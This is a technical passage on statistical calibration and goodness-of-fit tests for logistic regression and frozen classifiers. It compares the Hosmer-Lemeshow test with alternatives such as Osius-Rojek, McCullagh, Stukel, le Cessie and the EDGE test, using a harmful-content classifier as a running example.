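The cut between groups 3 and 4 gives the smallest p-value because it falls exactly where the scores change from too high to too low. A tester who saw the labels first could choose that cut, or choose a different one and report p = 0.12. The p-values are valid only if the tester fixes the groups without looking at the labels. (BAGofT, a test for fitted models, gets round this by choosing the groups on one part of the data and testing on another.)

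Lemeshow advises using at least six groups, because with fewer the test will almost always indicate a good fit. That advice suits fitted models, for which two groups would leave no degrees of freedom, but it does not apply to frozen classifiers, as the rejections with five and two groups show.

### Errors that cancel inside a group

A group's contribution depends only on its totals, so scores that are too high for some of its cases can offset scores that are too low for others. This happens when all 1,000 messages go into one group. Narrower groups reduce this cancellation, but each holds fewer labels.

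Wide groups also make the variance in the denominator too large. The formula treats every case in a group as if it had the group's mean score. The correct variance is the sum of s(1 − s) over the cases, which is smaller whenever the scores within a group differ. For the single group of 1,000 messages, the formula gives 204 × 0.796 = 162.4, while the sum is 116.9. The single group therefore has a p-value of 0.12, while the simple test of the totals at the start gave 0.06 for the same gap of 20. With the correct variances, the grouping into 1–3 and 4–5 has a p-value of 0.004 instead of 0.007.

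For a frozen classifier, the correction is easy to make by summing s(1 − s) over each group instead of using the mean score. For fitted models, Pigeon and Heyse proposed rescaling each group's variance by a factor that allows for the spread of scores. Ebrahim and El-Kotory note that the correction makes no difference when the scores in each group are nearly equal, which is usually true of the middle deciles. It is more likely to matter in the top decile. In one of Lemeshow's tables, the highest score is 0.46 in the ninth decile and 0.96 in the tenth.

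### Faults that do not vary with the score

More data and narrower groups do not help the test detect a fault that is unrelated to the score. In the earlier toy example, messages of kind B (true probability 0.30) and kind C (0.50) all have a score of 0.40. In a group with 250 of each, the scores predict 200 harmful messages and about 200 will be harmful, so the group adds almost nothing to the statistic. If the tester separates the two kinds, the prediction is 100 for each, but about 75 will be harmful in B and 125 in C. Each kind then adds about 10.4 to the statistic, and the total of 20.8 on 2 degrees of freedom is very strong evidence of misfit.

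Hosmer and colleagues simulated a less artificial case. The data had a continuous input x, between −3 and 3, and a yes-or-no input that split the cases in half. In the most extreme version, the true probability rose from 0.1 to 0.2 across the range of x in one half and from 0.1 to 0.9 in the other. The fitted model used only x, so it gave cases with the same x the same score, whichever half they were in. At the top of the range, cases with scores near 0.55 had true probabilities of either 0.2 or 0.9. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected this model in 6.8% of samples of 500, barely more often than it would reject a correct model.

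None of the other eight tests in the study rejected the model in more than 12% of samples. It is close to calibrated, so a test has to use the omitted input to detect the fault. In 1980, Tsiatis proposed grouping cases by their inputs instead of their scores, which reveals such faults if the tester picks the right inputs. For a classifier of messages, the obvious candidates are language, topic, length and source.

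### Power spread over many directions

A test with G degrees of freedom is sensitive to any pattern of gaps across the G groups, but real miscalibration usually has a simple shape. In the running example, low scores are too high and high scores are too low, a pattern that the calibration slope describes with one number. A test for that pattern alone needs less evidence to reject.

The *noncentrality* is the amount that misfit adds to the average value of a chi-square statistic, and it grows in proportion to the number of labels. To detect a fault with 80% power at the 5% level, a chi-square test needs a noncentrality of 7.8 with 1 degree of freedom, 12.8 with 5 and 16.2 with 10. A ten-group test therefore needs about twice as many labels as a test with 1 degree of freedom that targets exactly the right fault, even if grouping loses no information. A test that targets the wrong fault loses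 this advantage and can miss the real one entirely.

Both effects appear in the simulations of Hosmer and colleagues. They generated data with a mildly curved relationship between x and the logit and fitted a straight line. With 500 cases, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected the line in 80% of samples. Two tests that each have a single direction, a standardised Pearson test and a test based on the sum of squared differences between label and score, rejected it in 90%. Stukel's test has only two degrees of freedom, but it is designed to detect a different fault, an S-shaped curve with the wrong tails, and it rejected the line in 68%. In the 2026 benchmark, too, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test was less powerful than the best tests for fitted models.

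### Few labels and rare positives

Small samples weaken every test, but a grouped test also splits the few labels among its groups. With 100 cases instead of 500, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test rejected the straight line above in only 29% of samples. Hosmer and colleagues also simulated probabilities that followed curves other than the logistic one. The test then rejected the logistic model in 2% to 17% of samples of 100 cases, depending on the curve, and in 22% to 30% of samples of 500.

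Halving the running example has the same effect. Suppose there are 500 messages in five groups of 100, with 1, 3, 9, 30 and 69 labelled harmful. The observed shares are unchanged, but the statistic falls to 6.17 and the p-value rises to 0.29. The top scores are still 9 percentage points too low, but the test no longer detects the error.

Rare positives cause a separate problem, because the chi-square distribution is a good approximation only when the expected counts are not too small. Lemeshow gives a table of 200 intensive-care patients in ten groups, with an overall statistic of 4.0 (p = 0.86). The lowest-risk group has 20 patients and 0.1 expected deaths, and none of them died. A single death in that group would have added about 8 to the statistic, tripling it.

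The lowest groups of a harmful-content classifier often look like this. If 200 messages have a mean score of 0.0005, the expected number of harmful ones is again 0.1, and one mislabelled message adds about 8 to the test statistic. Merging the lowest groups before looking at the labels removes the problem but hides differences among them. If neighbouring groups are miscalibrated in the same direction, merging them can also increase the power of the test, as the grouping into 1–3 and 4–5 did. Lemeshow's warning that merging lowers power because it reduces the number of groups therefore does not always hold.

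### Trivial misfit in large samples

The noncentrality also explains why the test rejects nearly every model once the sample is large enough. Suppose the gaps in the running example were a tenth as large, so the scores were off by at most 0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 labels, the misfit would add about 0.12 to the average statistic, which is too little to detect. With 100,000 labels, it would add 12.3, and the five-group test would reject in nearly 80% of samples, rising to practically all samples with a million labels.

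A reader of Allison's blog at Statistical Horizons got a significant result on a data set of nearly 100,000 people, although the observed and expected counts in the table were very close. Another reader, with several million cases, found that the same model failed the test on the full data but passed on a smaller random sample. Allison replied that any goodness-of-fit test can have this problem. These rejections are correct, because no real model is exactly right and the null hypothesis is therefore false. But the operator of a moderation system wants to know whether the misfit matters, and the test doesn't show that. Statisticians have proposed three main fixes.

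**More groups.** Paul, Pennell and Lemeshow (2013) proposed to use up the extra power by increasing the number of groups with the sample. Lemeshow gives their rule for n cases with m positives:

G = max{ 10, min[ m/2, (n − m)/2, 2 + 8(n/1000)² ] }.

This gives 10 groups for 1,000 cases, 34 for 2,000 and 130 for 4,000. The rule uses the square of n because misfit adds an amount proportional to n to the statistic, while the statistic's chance variation grows only with the square root of the degrees of freedom. To keep the ratio of the two constant, the degrees of freedom must grow with n². The rule keeps the power near what it would be with 1,000 cases and ten groups.

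The method works over a limited range. At 25,000 cases the formula gives about 5,000 groups. In larger samples the cap of m/2 usually limits the number of groups, and the power rises again. When positives are rare, the cap applies at much smaller sample sizes. For 20,000 messages of which 1% are harmful, the formula gives 3,202 groups, but the cap reduces this to 100, each with an average of two harmful messages. *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow test for large data sets* (Yu, Xu and Zhu, 2017) reports that the method also performs poorly for some models with fewer than 25,000 cases. The method's standard of acceptable misfit is also arbitrary, because it is based on what a ten-group test tends to miss in 1,000 cases.

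Lemeshow later began to run the test with many different numbers of groups. For the intensive-care model, 28 choices between 10 and 1,000 groups gave p-values from 0.058 to 0.83 on the development data. On the validation data, 14 of 15 choices gave p-values above 0.05, but 50 groups gave 0.02, while 40 gave 0.41 and 60 gave 0.17. This spread shows the risk of relying on one choice. The p-values together do not amount to a test, because they all come from the same labels and no rule sets how many can be small before the model is rejected.

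Lai and Liu's subsampling method, as Ebrahim and El-Kotory describe it, keeps the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic but reduces a huge data set to a standard size. In a study that Lemeshow summarises, Bartley, Pennell, Lemeshow and Phillips tried a version of this on simulated data. They drew 100 subsamples from each data set, ran the test on each subsample and counted the significant results. For data sets of at least 100,000 cases, they recommend drawing subsamples of 5,000 and concluding that the model fits poorly if more than 10 of the 100 tests are significant.

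If the 100 tests were independent, a correct model would produce about 5 significant results and would exceed 10 only about 1% of the time. But 100 subsets of 5,000 use each of 100,000 cases five times on average, so the test results tend to agree. As a result, the method rejected the true model too often in simulations with fewer than 100,000 cases. With subsets smaller than 5,000, it lacked the power to detect poor models. Connelly and Lalonde, in *Examining Model Fit for Logistic Regression on Large Data Sets*, propose a related remedy based on bootstrapping, for data sets from 100,000 cases to more than a million. In subsampling, the subset size implicitly determines which faults are acceptable, namely those that 5,000 labels would usually fail to reveal.

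**Testing against a stated tolerance.** The third repair makes the tolerance explicit. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020), in *Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models in large samples*, divide the noncentrality λ by the sample size and so obtain a measure of misfit that does not grow with the number of labels. Liu and Fernández (2020), in *Discussion on “Assessing the goodness of fit of logistic regression models*, give the formulas:

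ε = √(λ/n), estimated by √( max(C − df, 0) / n ),

where df is the number of degrees of freedom. The null hypothesis is no longer that the fit is perfect but that ε is at most some acceptable value ε₀. The p-value comes from a noncentral chi-square distribution with noncentrality ε₀²n, so the critical value rises with the sample. The software package *largesamplehl* implements the test.

The quantity ε is roughly the typical gap between observed frequency and mean score, in units of √(s̄(1 − s̄)), the standard deviation of a single label. In the running example, the estimate of ε is √((12.34 − 5)/1000) = 0.086. This corresponds to a gap of about 4 percentage points for scores near 0.5, where a label has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 2.6 percentage points for scores near 0.1.

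The suggested default for ε₀ is the misfit at which a million cases would, on average, give a statistic equal to the 5% critical value. For a fitted model with ten groups, that is 0.0027, or a gap of about 0.14 percentage points for scores near 0.5. This default is far stricter than most uses of a classifier require. It also barely raises the critical value in ordinary samples, since the noncentrality ε₀²n is only about 0.04 with 5,000 cases.

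Liu and Fernández extended the method to outcomes with three to five ordered categories and simulated models with slight misfit. With a million cases, the ordinary test rejected these models in 52% to 72% of data sets at the 5% level. The modified test never rejected them at any sample size from 25,000 upwards. Liu and Fernández concluded that the modified test seems more conservative for ordered outcomes, but a slip in their formula is a more likely explanation. They print the noncentrality as ε₀n instead of ε₀²n, which for three categories and 25,000 cases gives about 81 instead of 0.3. With the correct value, the modified test should reject almost as often as the ordinary one, which rejected about 4% of the time at that sample size. If the simulations used the printed formula, their results are weak evidence about the method itself.

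A tester can choose a tolerance that suits the application. Suppose the operator in the running example accepts an ε of 0.05, which allows gaps of 2.5 percentage points for scores near 0.5 and 1.5 points for scores near 0.1. The statistic of 12.34 then has a p-value of about 0.14, so the test does not reject the claim that the misfit is tolerable, but it does not show that the claim is true. The estimated ε of 0.086 is above the tolerance, and with so few labels a much worse classifier could also pass. Nattino and colleagues also provide confidence intervals for ε, which are more useful here because an interval entirely below the tolerance is positive evidence that the fit is good enough.

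The measure also has the other limits of grouping. Merging all 1,000 messages into one group lowers the estimate of ε from 0.086 to 0.038, and kinds B and C would still add nothing to it. A tolerance is therefore meaningful only for a fixed set of groups.

### Complex models with repeated cases

Another weakness affects only fitted models. Surjanovic and Loughin simulated correct models with between 2 and 25 coefficients, each fitted to 500 cases. When every case had its own covariate pattern, the test rejected these models about as often as it should. When the cases shared 100 or 50 patterns, with 5 or 10 cases each, it rejected them less often as the number of coefficients grew. Its power to detect wrong models falls for the same reason. Using 26 groups instead of 10 did not fix the problem, which also occurred when cases were only nearly identical.

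A model with as many coefficients as patterns can reproduce the observed frequency of every pattern exactly. Each group's expected count then equals its observed count, and the statistic is zero whatever the labels are. A model with 25 coefficients and 50 patterns has the same effect to a lesser degree, but the test still uses G − 2 degrees of freedom.

Surjanovic and Loughin recommend a generalised version of the test for such data. It replaces the separate variances in the denominator with a full covariance matrix that accounts for the fitted coefficients, and it usually has G − 1 degrees of freedom. Its weakness is the opposite of the original test's, as it can reject correct models too often when the model is large for the sample. They suggest using it when patterns average at least five cases each and the model has no more than one coefficient per 20 cases and one per two patterns. For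 larger models in small samples, they suggest running both tests, because the original may understate the misfit and the generalised version may overstate it.

Moderation data often contain near-copies, such as spam templates with small changes, so a logistic model fitted to them could have this problem. A frozen classifier avoids it because no coefficients were fitted to the test labels.

### A familiar first check

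Despite these limits, the test is worth keeping. It usually rejects correct models at about the intended rate. Hosmer and colleagues found rejection rates of 3.2% to 6.4% in nine settings with correct models, close to the target of 5%. The test needs only scores and labels, works on any classifier, and is simple enough to check by hand. Readers in medicine know it and can compare the result with published ones.

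The table of observed and expected counts behind the statistic is often more useful than the p-value. Hosmer and colleagues recommend other tests as the main evidence and keep the Hosmer-Lemeshow test for confirmation, partly because people without statistical training can read its table. In their birth-weight example, the table showed more low-weight babies than expected in the seventh decile, which the p-value could not reveal. In the running example, an operator can see that the highest-scoring fifth of messages contains 138 harmful ones, while the scores predicted 120.

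A tester who uses the Hosmer-Lemeshow test should choose the groups before seeing the labels, use G degrees of freedom for a frozen classifier, and publish the table of observed and expected counts along with the p-value. If another equally reasonable grouping reverses the test's result, the evidence was weak, and a test that does not depend on groups is the better next step.

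## Tests for a model checked on the data that fitted it

Several tests detect common faults better than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test when an analyst checks a logistic regression on its own training labels. They check for different patterns in the errors, but all of them must account for the fact that fitting the model makes some patterns impossible.

Let e_i = y_i − π_i be the difference between a case's label and its fitted probability, and let v_i = π_i(1 − π_i) be the variance of the label if the model is right. To look for a particular fault, the analyst gives each case a weight g_i and adds up the products g_i e_i. If the model is right, the sum should be close to zero. For a frozen classifier its variance would be Σ v_i g_i². For a fitted model the variance is smaller, because, as explained earlier, the errors sum to zero after multiplication by any weighted sum of the inputs. Only the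 part of g_i that the inputs cannot reproduce contributes. The analyst isolates it by regressing g_i on the model's inputs, with v_i as the regression weights. If ĝ_i is the prediction from this regression, the variance is

Σ v_i (g_i − ĝ_i)².

The tests of Osius and Rojek, McCullagh and Stukel all rest on this result, with different choices of g_i.

### Osius-Rojek and McCullagh

On ungrouped data, as shown earlier, Pearson's chi-square X² equals n plus Σ c_i e_i, where c_i = (1 − 2π_i)/v_i. The formula above gives the correct spread for this sum. Osius and Rojek published a test of this kind in 1992. Ebrahim's thesis sets out the steps for ungrouped data:

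1. Fit the model and note the number of cases n, the number of coefficients p (including the intercept) and the fitted probabilities π_i.
2. For each case, compute v_i = π_i(1 − π_i) and c_i = (1 − 2π_i)/v_i.
3. Compute X² = Σ (y_i − π_i)²/v_i.
4. Regress c_i on the model's inputs and an intercept by weighted least squares, with weights v_i, and call the predictions ĉ_i.
5. Compute RSS = Σ v_i (c_i − ĉ_i)², the residual sum of squares of that regression.
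6. Compute Z = (X² − (n − p)) / √RSS.
7. Compare Z with a standard normal distribution. Values far from zero in either direction are evidence of misfit.

In the running example, an analyst could recalibrate the scores by fitting a logistic regression of the 1,000 labels on the logit of the original score. The fitted intercept is 0.37 and the slope is 1.22. The recalibrated scores are fitted to these labels, so checking them on the same labels requires a test for fitted models.

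| Group | Labelled harmful | Fitted harmful | Fitted probability | c | ĉ | Share of RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.012 | 80.1 | 31.1 | 72% |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 | 0.038 | 25.1 | 23.0 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 18 | 18.0 | 0.090 | 10.0 | 16.5 | 9% |
| 4 | 60 | 55.0 | 0.275 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 11% |
| 5 | 138 | 140.9 | 0.704 | −2.0 | −5.9 | 8% |

Here X² is 938.3, n − p is 998 and RSS is 8,142, so Z = −59.7/90.2 = −0.66. The p-value is 0.51, so the test detects no misfit in the recalibrated scores. The last column shows that the test is most sensitive to the lowest group, which contributes nearly three quarters of the variance. That group contains two harmful messages, and a third would move Z by about half a standard deviation. The test is therefore good at detecting errors in fitted probabilities near 0 or 1 but poor at detecting them near 0.5, where c_i is zero.

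McCullagh's test, from 1985, uses the same X² but works out its mean and variance conditional on the fitted coefficients. For ungrouped data these are

mean = n − p − ½ Σ (1 − 6v_i) h_i + ½ Σ ĉ_i v_i (1 − 2π_i) h_i,

variance = (1 − p/n) · RSS,

where h_i is large for cases with unusual inputs. (In matrix notation, h_i = x_iᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x_i, with the v_i on the diagonal of W.) In the recalibrated example the mean changes from 998 to 997.7, and Z is still −0.66. The corrections matter more in small samples.

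Copas's test uses the sum of squared errors Σ e_i² without dividing by v_i, which makes the statistic less volatile. This is equivalent to choosing the weights g_i = 1 − 2π_i, which lie between −1 and 1, so no single case can dominate. Spiegelhalter's test for frozen classifiers uses the same weights but does not correct for fitting. In the recalibrated example, this omission makes its standard deviation 5.9 instead of 1.4. The test therefore almost never rejects a fitted model.

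### Stukel's test for a bent link

Logistic regression assumes that the logit of the probability equals η, a weighted sum of the inputs. This assumption, the *logistic link*, can fail even if the model has all the right inputs. Stukel's test, from 1988, allows the relationship to bend separately on each side of a probability of one half:

logit(π) = η + α₁η² if η > 0, and logit(π) = η + α₂η² if η ≤ 0.

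The logistic link is right if α₁ and α₂ are both zero. At η = 2, this link gives a probability of 0.88. The probability would be 0.95 with α₁ = 0.25 and 0.73 with α₁ = −0.25.

The analyst does not have to fit this larger model. The test instead uses two sums of errors weighted by η², U₁ over the cases with η > 0 and U₂ over the rest. Their covariance matrix V comes from the same regression on the inputs as before. If the logistic link is right, the statistic UᵀV⁻¹U, with U = (U₁, U₂)ᵀ, has approximately a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. This is a *score test*, which measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes as α₁ and α₂ move away from zero.

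Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, reports that one distributed software version of the test incorrectly adds two correlated components as if they were independent. That version had a median false-alarm rate of 6.6%, compared with 4.9% for the correct joint test.

### Smoothing the errors of similar cases

Tests that weight cases by their scores tend to miss errors that cancel among cases with the same score. Le Cessie and van Houwelingen's test, from 1991, compares cases with similar inputs instead. It starts from the standardised errors r_i = e_i/√v_i and replaces each one with the average over its neighbourhood:

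r̃_i = Σ_j w_ij r_j / Σ_j w_ij.

In the simplest version, w_ij is 1 if case j lies within a set distance of case i and 0 otherwise, and the distance is chosen so that a neighbourhood holds about √n cases. If neighbourhood i holds m_i cases, the statistic is

T = (1/n) Σ m_i r̃_i².

If the model is correct, each term has a mean of 1 before correcting for the fact that the model was fitted to the same data. The analyst computes the corrected mean and variance of T, then compares T with a chi-square distribution rescaled to have that mean and variance.

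The toy example shows the benefit for messages of kinds B and C, which share a score of 0.40 but have true probabilities of 0.30 and 0.50. With 1,000 such messages, a neighbourhood holds about 32. If the distance between messages reflects their kind, most neighbourhoods contain only B or only C, and their terms average about 2.2 and 2.4 instead of 1.

The result depends on how the analyst defines and weights a neighbourhood. With many inputs, few cases are close to each other in all of them. The original version suits only continuous inputs, but a second version, published in 1995, handles categories. Computing time also limits the test. In Ebrahim's timings, the published form took 5.6 seconds for 1,000 cases and 21 minutes for 5,000.

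### Adding up the errors in order

The Stute-Zhu test, from 2002, needs neither groups nor neighbourhoods. The analyst sorts the cases by fitted probability and keeps a running total of the errors, C_k = e_(1) + … + e_(k). Under a correct model the total wanders around zero, while a run of scores that are all too high or all too low pushes it steadily in one direction. The statistic is

T = (1/n²) Σ C_k².

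In the recalibrated example, the running total at the ends of the five groups is −0.5, −2.1, −2.1, +2.9 and 0. With the original scores, it is −2, −6, −8, +2 and +20. The running total always ends at zero for a fitted model with an intercept.

There is no standard table for the distribution of T, so the analyst simulates it with a *bootstrap*. Each round, the analyst redraws the labels and refits the model to account for the effect of fitting, as Tygert and Ward did for the deviance, and also sorts the cases again.

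Sorting by fitted probability has the same weakness as grouping by it, because opposite errors at the same score cancel in the running total. To avoid this, Tygert and Ward sorted the cases by the predictions of a larger model. Their statistic, which they compared with the deviance, is the largest absolute value of the resulting running total. On their data set of 575 cases, they also tested a model that left out only two products of other inputs. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test gave p = 0.78. The running total gave p = 0.12 with the cases sorted by the tested model's own predictions, and p = 0.005 with them sorted by the predictions of the model that included both products. The method works only if the analyst can name the missing inputs. The simulation also has to refit the larger model each time, because that model's predictions depend on the labels too.

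### Learning the groups from part of the data

BAGofT (binary regression adaptive goodness-of-fit test), which Zhang, Ding and Yang published in 2023, is a grouped chi-square test that uses the data to choose the groups. It splits the cases into two parts. On the first part, it uses a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) to look for groups in which labels and fitted probabilities disagree most. On the second part, it compares observed and expected counts in those groups. With K groups, the statistic has approximately a chi-square distribution with K degrees of freedom. The chosen groups can reflect chance patterns in the first part, but these are unlikely to recur in the second, so the test does not reject a correct model too often.

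The method is best at finding irregular faults that nobody thought to look for. In Ebrahim's simulations, it rejected models whose errors followed a fast wave in 100% of data sets and models whose errors followed a sawtooth in 80%. It is weaker against simple faults because each split leaves fewer labels for the test. The results also vary between splits, so the published software averages over 100 splits and simulates the reference distribution. This requires 10,100 model fits, which take about six and a half minutes for 1,000 cases.

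### The July 2026 benchmark

Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared about 25 tests on simulated data with one label per case. To measure size, they fitted correct models to inputs from five distributions: two uniform, one normal, one skewed, with positives mostly rare, and one combining three inputs. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each setting, with sample sizes from 200 to 5,000.

To measure power, they fitted models that left out either a squared term or an interaction, and tested a slight and a pronounced version of each. The slight squared term had a coefficient of 0.035. In the pronounced version, a straight line could not follow the true probability, which was 0.40 at one end of the input's range, fell to 0.05 a quarter of the way along, and then rose to 0.95.

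The Stute-Zhu and Copas tests rejected correct models close to 5% of the time throughout, and McCullagh's test mostly did too. The Osius-Rojek test rejected 7–10% of correct models at 200 cases in the sparsest settings, but its rate approached 5% as the sample grew. Pearson's chi-square, the deviance, and the F-test and bootstrap versions of Hosmer-Lemeshow rejected far too many correct models, in some settings nearly all. Spiegelhalter's test and an e-value version of Hosmer-Lemeshow rejected almost no models, right or wrong.

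McCullagh's test had the most power overall and detected the pronounced interaction in more than 70% of data sets with only 200 cases. The Osius-Rojek, le Cessie and Stute-Zhu tests also did well, and all four outperformed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Ebrahim and El-Kotory recommend these four and the GiViTI test as a core set, and suggest running at least two of the five and drawing a smoothed reliability diagram.

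The result for the interaction differs from the simulations of Hosmer and colleagues, in which no test rejected more than 12% of the time with 500 cases, because the two studies fitted different models. The true probabilities were the same in both, rising steeply in one half of the cases and only from 0.1 to 0.2 in the other. The model in the older study ignored which half a case belonged to, while the one in the benchmark included it and left out only the interaction. The benchmark's model therefore has to use the same slope in both halves, and its best fit gives the flatter half scores from about 0.03 to 0.37. At a score of 0.03, positives in that half are three times as common as predicted, and each adds over 30 to Pearson's X². Tests based on X² do well here because they are most sensitive to positives with low scores.

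McCullagh's lead over Osius-Rojek needs a different explanation, because both tests standardise X² by nearly the same mean and variance. One possibility is that McCullagh's test used a one-sided p-value. In Ebrahim's thesis, McCullagh's test rejects only when X² is large, while Osius-Rojek rejects when it is either large or small. The benchmark allows either rule for McCullagh's test. A one-sided test of this kind has more power when the fault raises X², as it does here, and less when the fault lowers it.

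The benchmark also covers a narrow range of faults. It includes no link faults, which Stukel's test was designed to detect, so it gives little reason to leave that test out. All grouped tests used ten groups. The models had at most three inputs and no penalty on the coefficients, and Ebrahim and El-Kotory say that the tests are largely untried on neural networks and other complex learners. Their ranking is therefore useful for a small logistic model, but it may not hold for a penalised activation probe with thousands of inputs.

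### A wrong model that is nearly calibrated

The low-birth-weight data that appeared earlier show how these tests behave on real cases. Of the 188 babies, 58 had a low birth weight. The model used the mother's age, weight, race and smoking, but left out the interactions of weight with age and of weight with smoking. Ebrahim and El-Kotory obtained these results:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| McCullagh | 0.94 |
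| Le Cessie-van Houwelingen | 0.72 |
| GiViTI | 0.59 |
| Osius-Rojek | 0.36 |
| Hosmer-Lemeshow | 0.26 |
| Stute-Zhu | 0.12 |
| Deviance, cases grouped by pattern | 0.027 |
| Farrington, cases grouped by pattern | 0.013 |

The last two tests use the 17 covariate patterns that occur two or three times in the data. Ebrahim and El-Kotory consider these tests sensitive to the missing interactions, but both results are weak evidence.

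The deviance was likely to look too large even for a correct model. Ebrahim's thesis reprints output from Kuss in which the five inputs lower the deviance by 20.0 compared with an intercept alone. With 58 positives among 188 cases, the ungrouped deviance is therefore about 212 on 182 degrees of freedom. By the entropy formula, a correct model with the same fitted probabilities would also have a deviance of about 212. Merging the repeated patterns lowers the deviance only to 208.5. Each pattern with a single case adds exactly 1 to Farrington's statistic, so the p-value of 0.013 depends only on the 17 repeated patterns, which contain at most 51 births.

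Other tests have rejected the model. In results that Hosmer and colleagues obtained in 1997 on nearly the same data, reprinted in the thesis, Stukel's test gave p = 0.036. One test based on smoothed errors gave p < 0.001, while another with a different smoothing rule gave p = 0.64. The gap between the p-values of 0.94 for McCullagh's test and 0.36 for the Osius-Rojek test probably comes from the software or the treatment of repeated patterns, because the two Z values in the same output from Kuss were almost identical (0.059 and −0.006).

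The interactions may still matter. The errors from leaving them out could largely cancel among mothers with the same fitted probability. The model would then be misspecified but nearly calibrated, and the GiViTI test, which compares only probabilities and outcomes, should not reject it. Le Cessie's test could in principle detect the misspecification, but with 188 births a neighbourhood contains about 14, too few to reveal a moderate error.

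Ebrahim and El-Kotory rely more on a smoothed curve of observed frequency against fitted probability. The curve waved around the diagonal, dipping below it between about 0.4 and 0.5. When they added the two interactions, it moved back towards the diagonal, which they took as proof that the wave was "real signal, not noise".

With so few births, the wave could easily be noise. If the curve near 0.45 averages over about 40 births, its standard error there is about 8 percentage points, so waves of that height will often occur by chance. The improvement after adding the interactions is also weak evidence for them, because fitting two more coefficients to the same labels will usually bring the curve closer to the diagonal even if the interactions aren't real. A fairer check would be to simulate many sets of labels from the model without interactions, refit that model to each set, draw the curve,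 and count how often the waves are at least as large as the observed one.

An analyst who suspects these two interactions can test them directly with the difference in deviance on 2 degrees of freedom. Here, however, the p-value would be too small, because Hosmer and colleagues found the interactions by exploring the same data.

### EDGE: many groups, few degrees of freedom

In August 2026 Ebrahim proposed a test called EDGE (Efficient Directed Grouped Examination) to recover the power that Hosmer-Lemeshow loses by spreading it over ten groups. It uses the same kind of groups and computes a standardised gap for each:

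r_g = (O_g − E_g)/√V_g,

where O_g and E_g are the observed and expected counts and V_g is the sum of π_i(1 − π_i) over the group. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic is essentially the sum of all the r_g². EDGE instead fits a smooth curve to the r_g by least squares and adds up the squares of the curve's values. The curve combines three shapes: a tilt, a single bend and a double bend. With the shapes as the columns of a matrix Z, the statistic is

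S = rᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀr.

If the model is correct, S is distributed approximately as a weighted sum of three chi-square variables with 1 degree of freedom each. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and account for the model having been fitted to the same data. The sum has three variables however many groups the analyst uses, so using more groups does not weaken the test. By default the test uses about 25 cases per group and at least ten groups, which gives 400 groups for 10,000 messages. A Hosmer-Lemeshow test with 400 groups would have 398 degrees of freedom.

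Ebrahim compared the tests in 158 simulated settings with wrong models, adjusting each test's cut-off so that all had the same false-alarm rate. EDGE's power was on average 0.064 higher than that of the ten-group Hosmer-Lemeshow test, or about six more detections per 100 data sets. The gain was 0.18 for link faults that bend one or both tails and 0.07 for omitted terms. EDGE's power was 0.46 lower than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test's for errors that oscillate quickly along the score, because its three shapes cannot fit them. Stukel's test was about as powerful as EDGE overall, with power 0.011 higher.

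Le Cessie's test did better when the model's fault did not vary smoothly with the score. It was best or tied for best in most of the settings with an omitted interaction. When the true calibration curve crossed the diagonal twice, it rejected the model in 496 of 500 data sets, while EDGE rejected it in only 37.

A study of hospital readmissions shows the practical benefit of a fixed number of degrees of freedom. Ebrahim fitted a model to data on 34,993 patients with diabetes and tested it with different numbers of groups, from 10 to 2,000. EDGE's p-value stayed below 0.001 throughout. The Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value was 0.041 with ten groups and between 0.10 and 0.50 with twenty or more.

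### A few corrupted inputs

Real data contain input errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in a patient's record or a message garbled before it reached the classifier. The score for such a case can be extreme, while the label reflects the actual patient or the original message. Some tests then reject a model that is right for all the other cases.

Ebrahim simulated data sets of 1,000 cases from correct models and multiplied one input by 4 or −4 in a few cases. The table gives the share of data sets in which each test rejected the model at the 5% level.

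| Corrupted cases per 1,000 | EDGE, 40 groups | EDGE, 10 groups | Hosmer-Lemeshow, 10 groups | Stukel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 1, input × 4 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| 10, input × 4 | 9.7% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 62.7% |
| 1, input × −4 | 5.4% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 36.4% |
| 10, input × −4 | 38.1% | 18.2% | 9.9% | 99.2% |

Grouping protects a test from odd cases by averaging each one with its neighbours. Suppose a harmful message gets a fitted probability of 0.001 because its text was garbled. On its own, it adds 999 to Pearson's statistic. In a group with 99 other messages whose scores average 0.05, it adds one to a count of harmful messages with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the group's standardised gap moves by less than 0.5. The protection fails when corrupted cases fill most of an extreme group, so larger groups tolerate more of them. Hosmer-Lemeshow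 held up best in the table, and Ebrahim recommends it when protection matters more than power.

The study did not include McCullagh's test or the ungrouped Osius-Rojek test, which the benchmark recommends, but their formulas suggest that both are very fragile. Adding the garbled message to the recalibrated running example would move the Osius-Rojek Z by about ten standard deviations, so that one message would be enough to reject the model. A harmless message that a reviewer mislabelled as harmful would have the same effect. Ebrahim did include the GiViTI test, also part of the recommended core, and its false-alarm rate rose to 8.9% with one exaggerated input per thousand and 40% with ten. The rate for Le Cessie's test stayed at 7.7% with ten, since it too averages over neighbouring cases.

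Automatic data cleaning did not solve the problem. When Ebrahim removed every case that standard influence diagnostics flagged, the tests rejected more than 95% of correct models, even in data without corruption. Refitting the model with a method that gives outliers less weight did not help either, because a corrupted case still gets its score from the corrupted input. An analyst who uses the Osius-Rojek or McCullagh test should at least examine the cases that contribute most to X² and report how the result changes without them.

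Tolerance of corrupted inputs is an advantage when checking whether the model itself is right. It can be a drawback if garbled messages are a regular part of the traffic, because the operator then uses their scores too. Grouping does not hide wrong labels the way it hides corrupted inputs. When Ebrahim changed the labels of the ten highest-risk cases from positive to negative, EDGE rejected the model in 67% of data sets and Stukel's test rejected it in 72%.

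### How independent the evidence is

Both 2026 studies are preprints, although the EDGE preprint lists a journal publication for the benchmark. They have the same first author, who also maintains *ebrahim.gof*, the R package that contains nearly all the tests, so errors in the software could affect both studies. Ebrahim had to correct two errors in existing code, a missing step in an implementation of le Cessie's test and one line of the BAGofT package.

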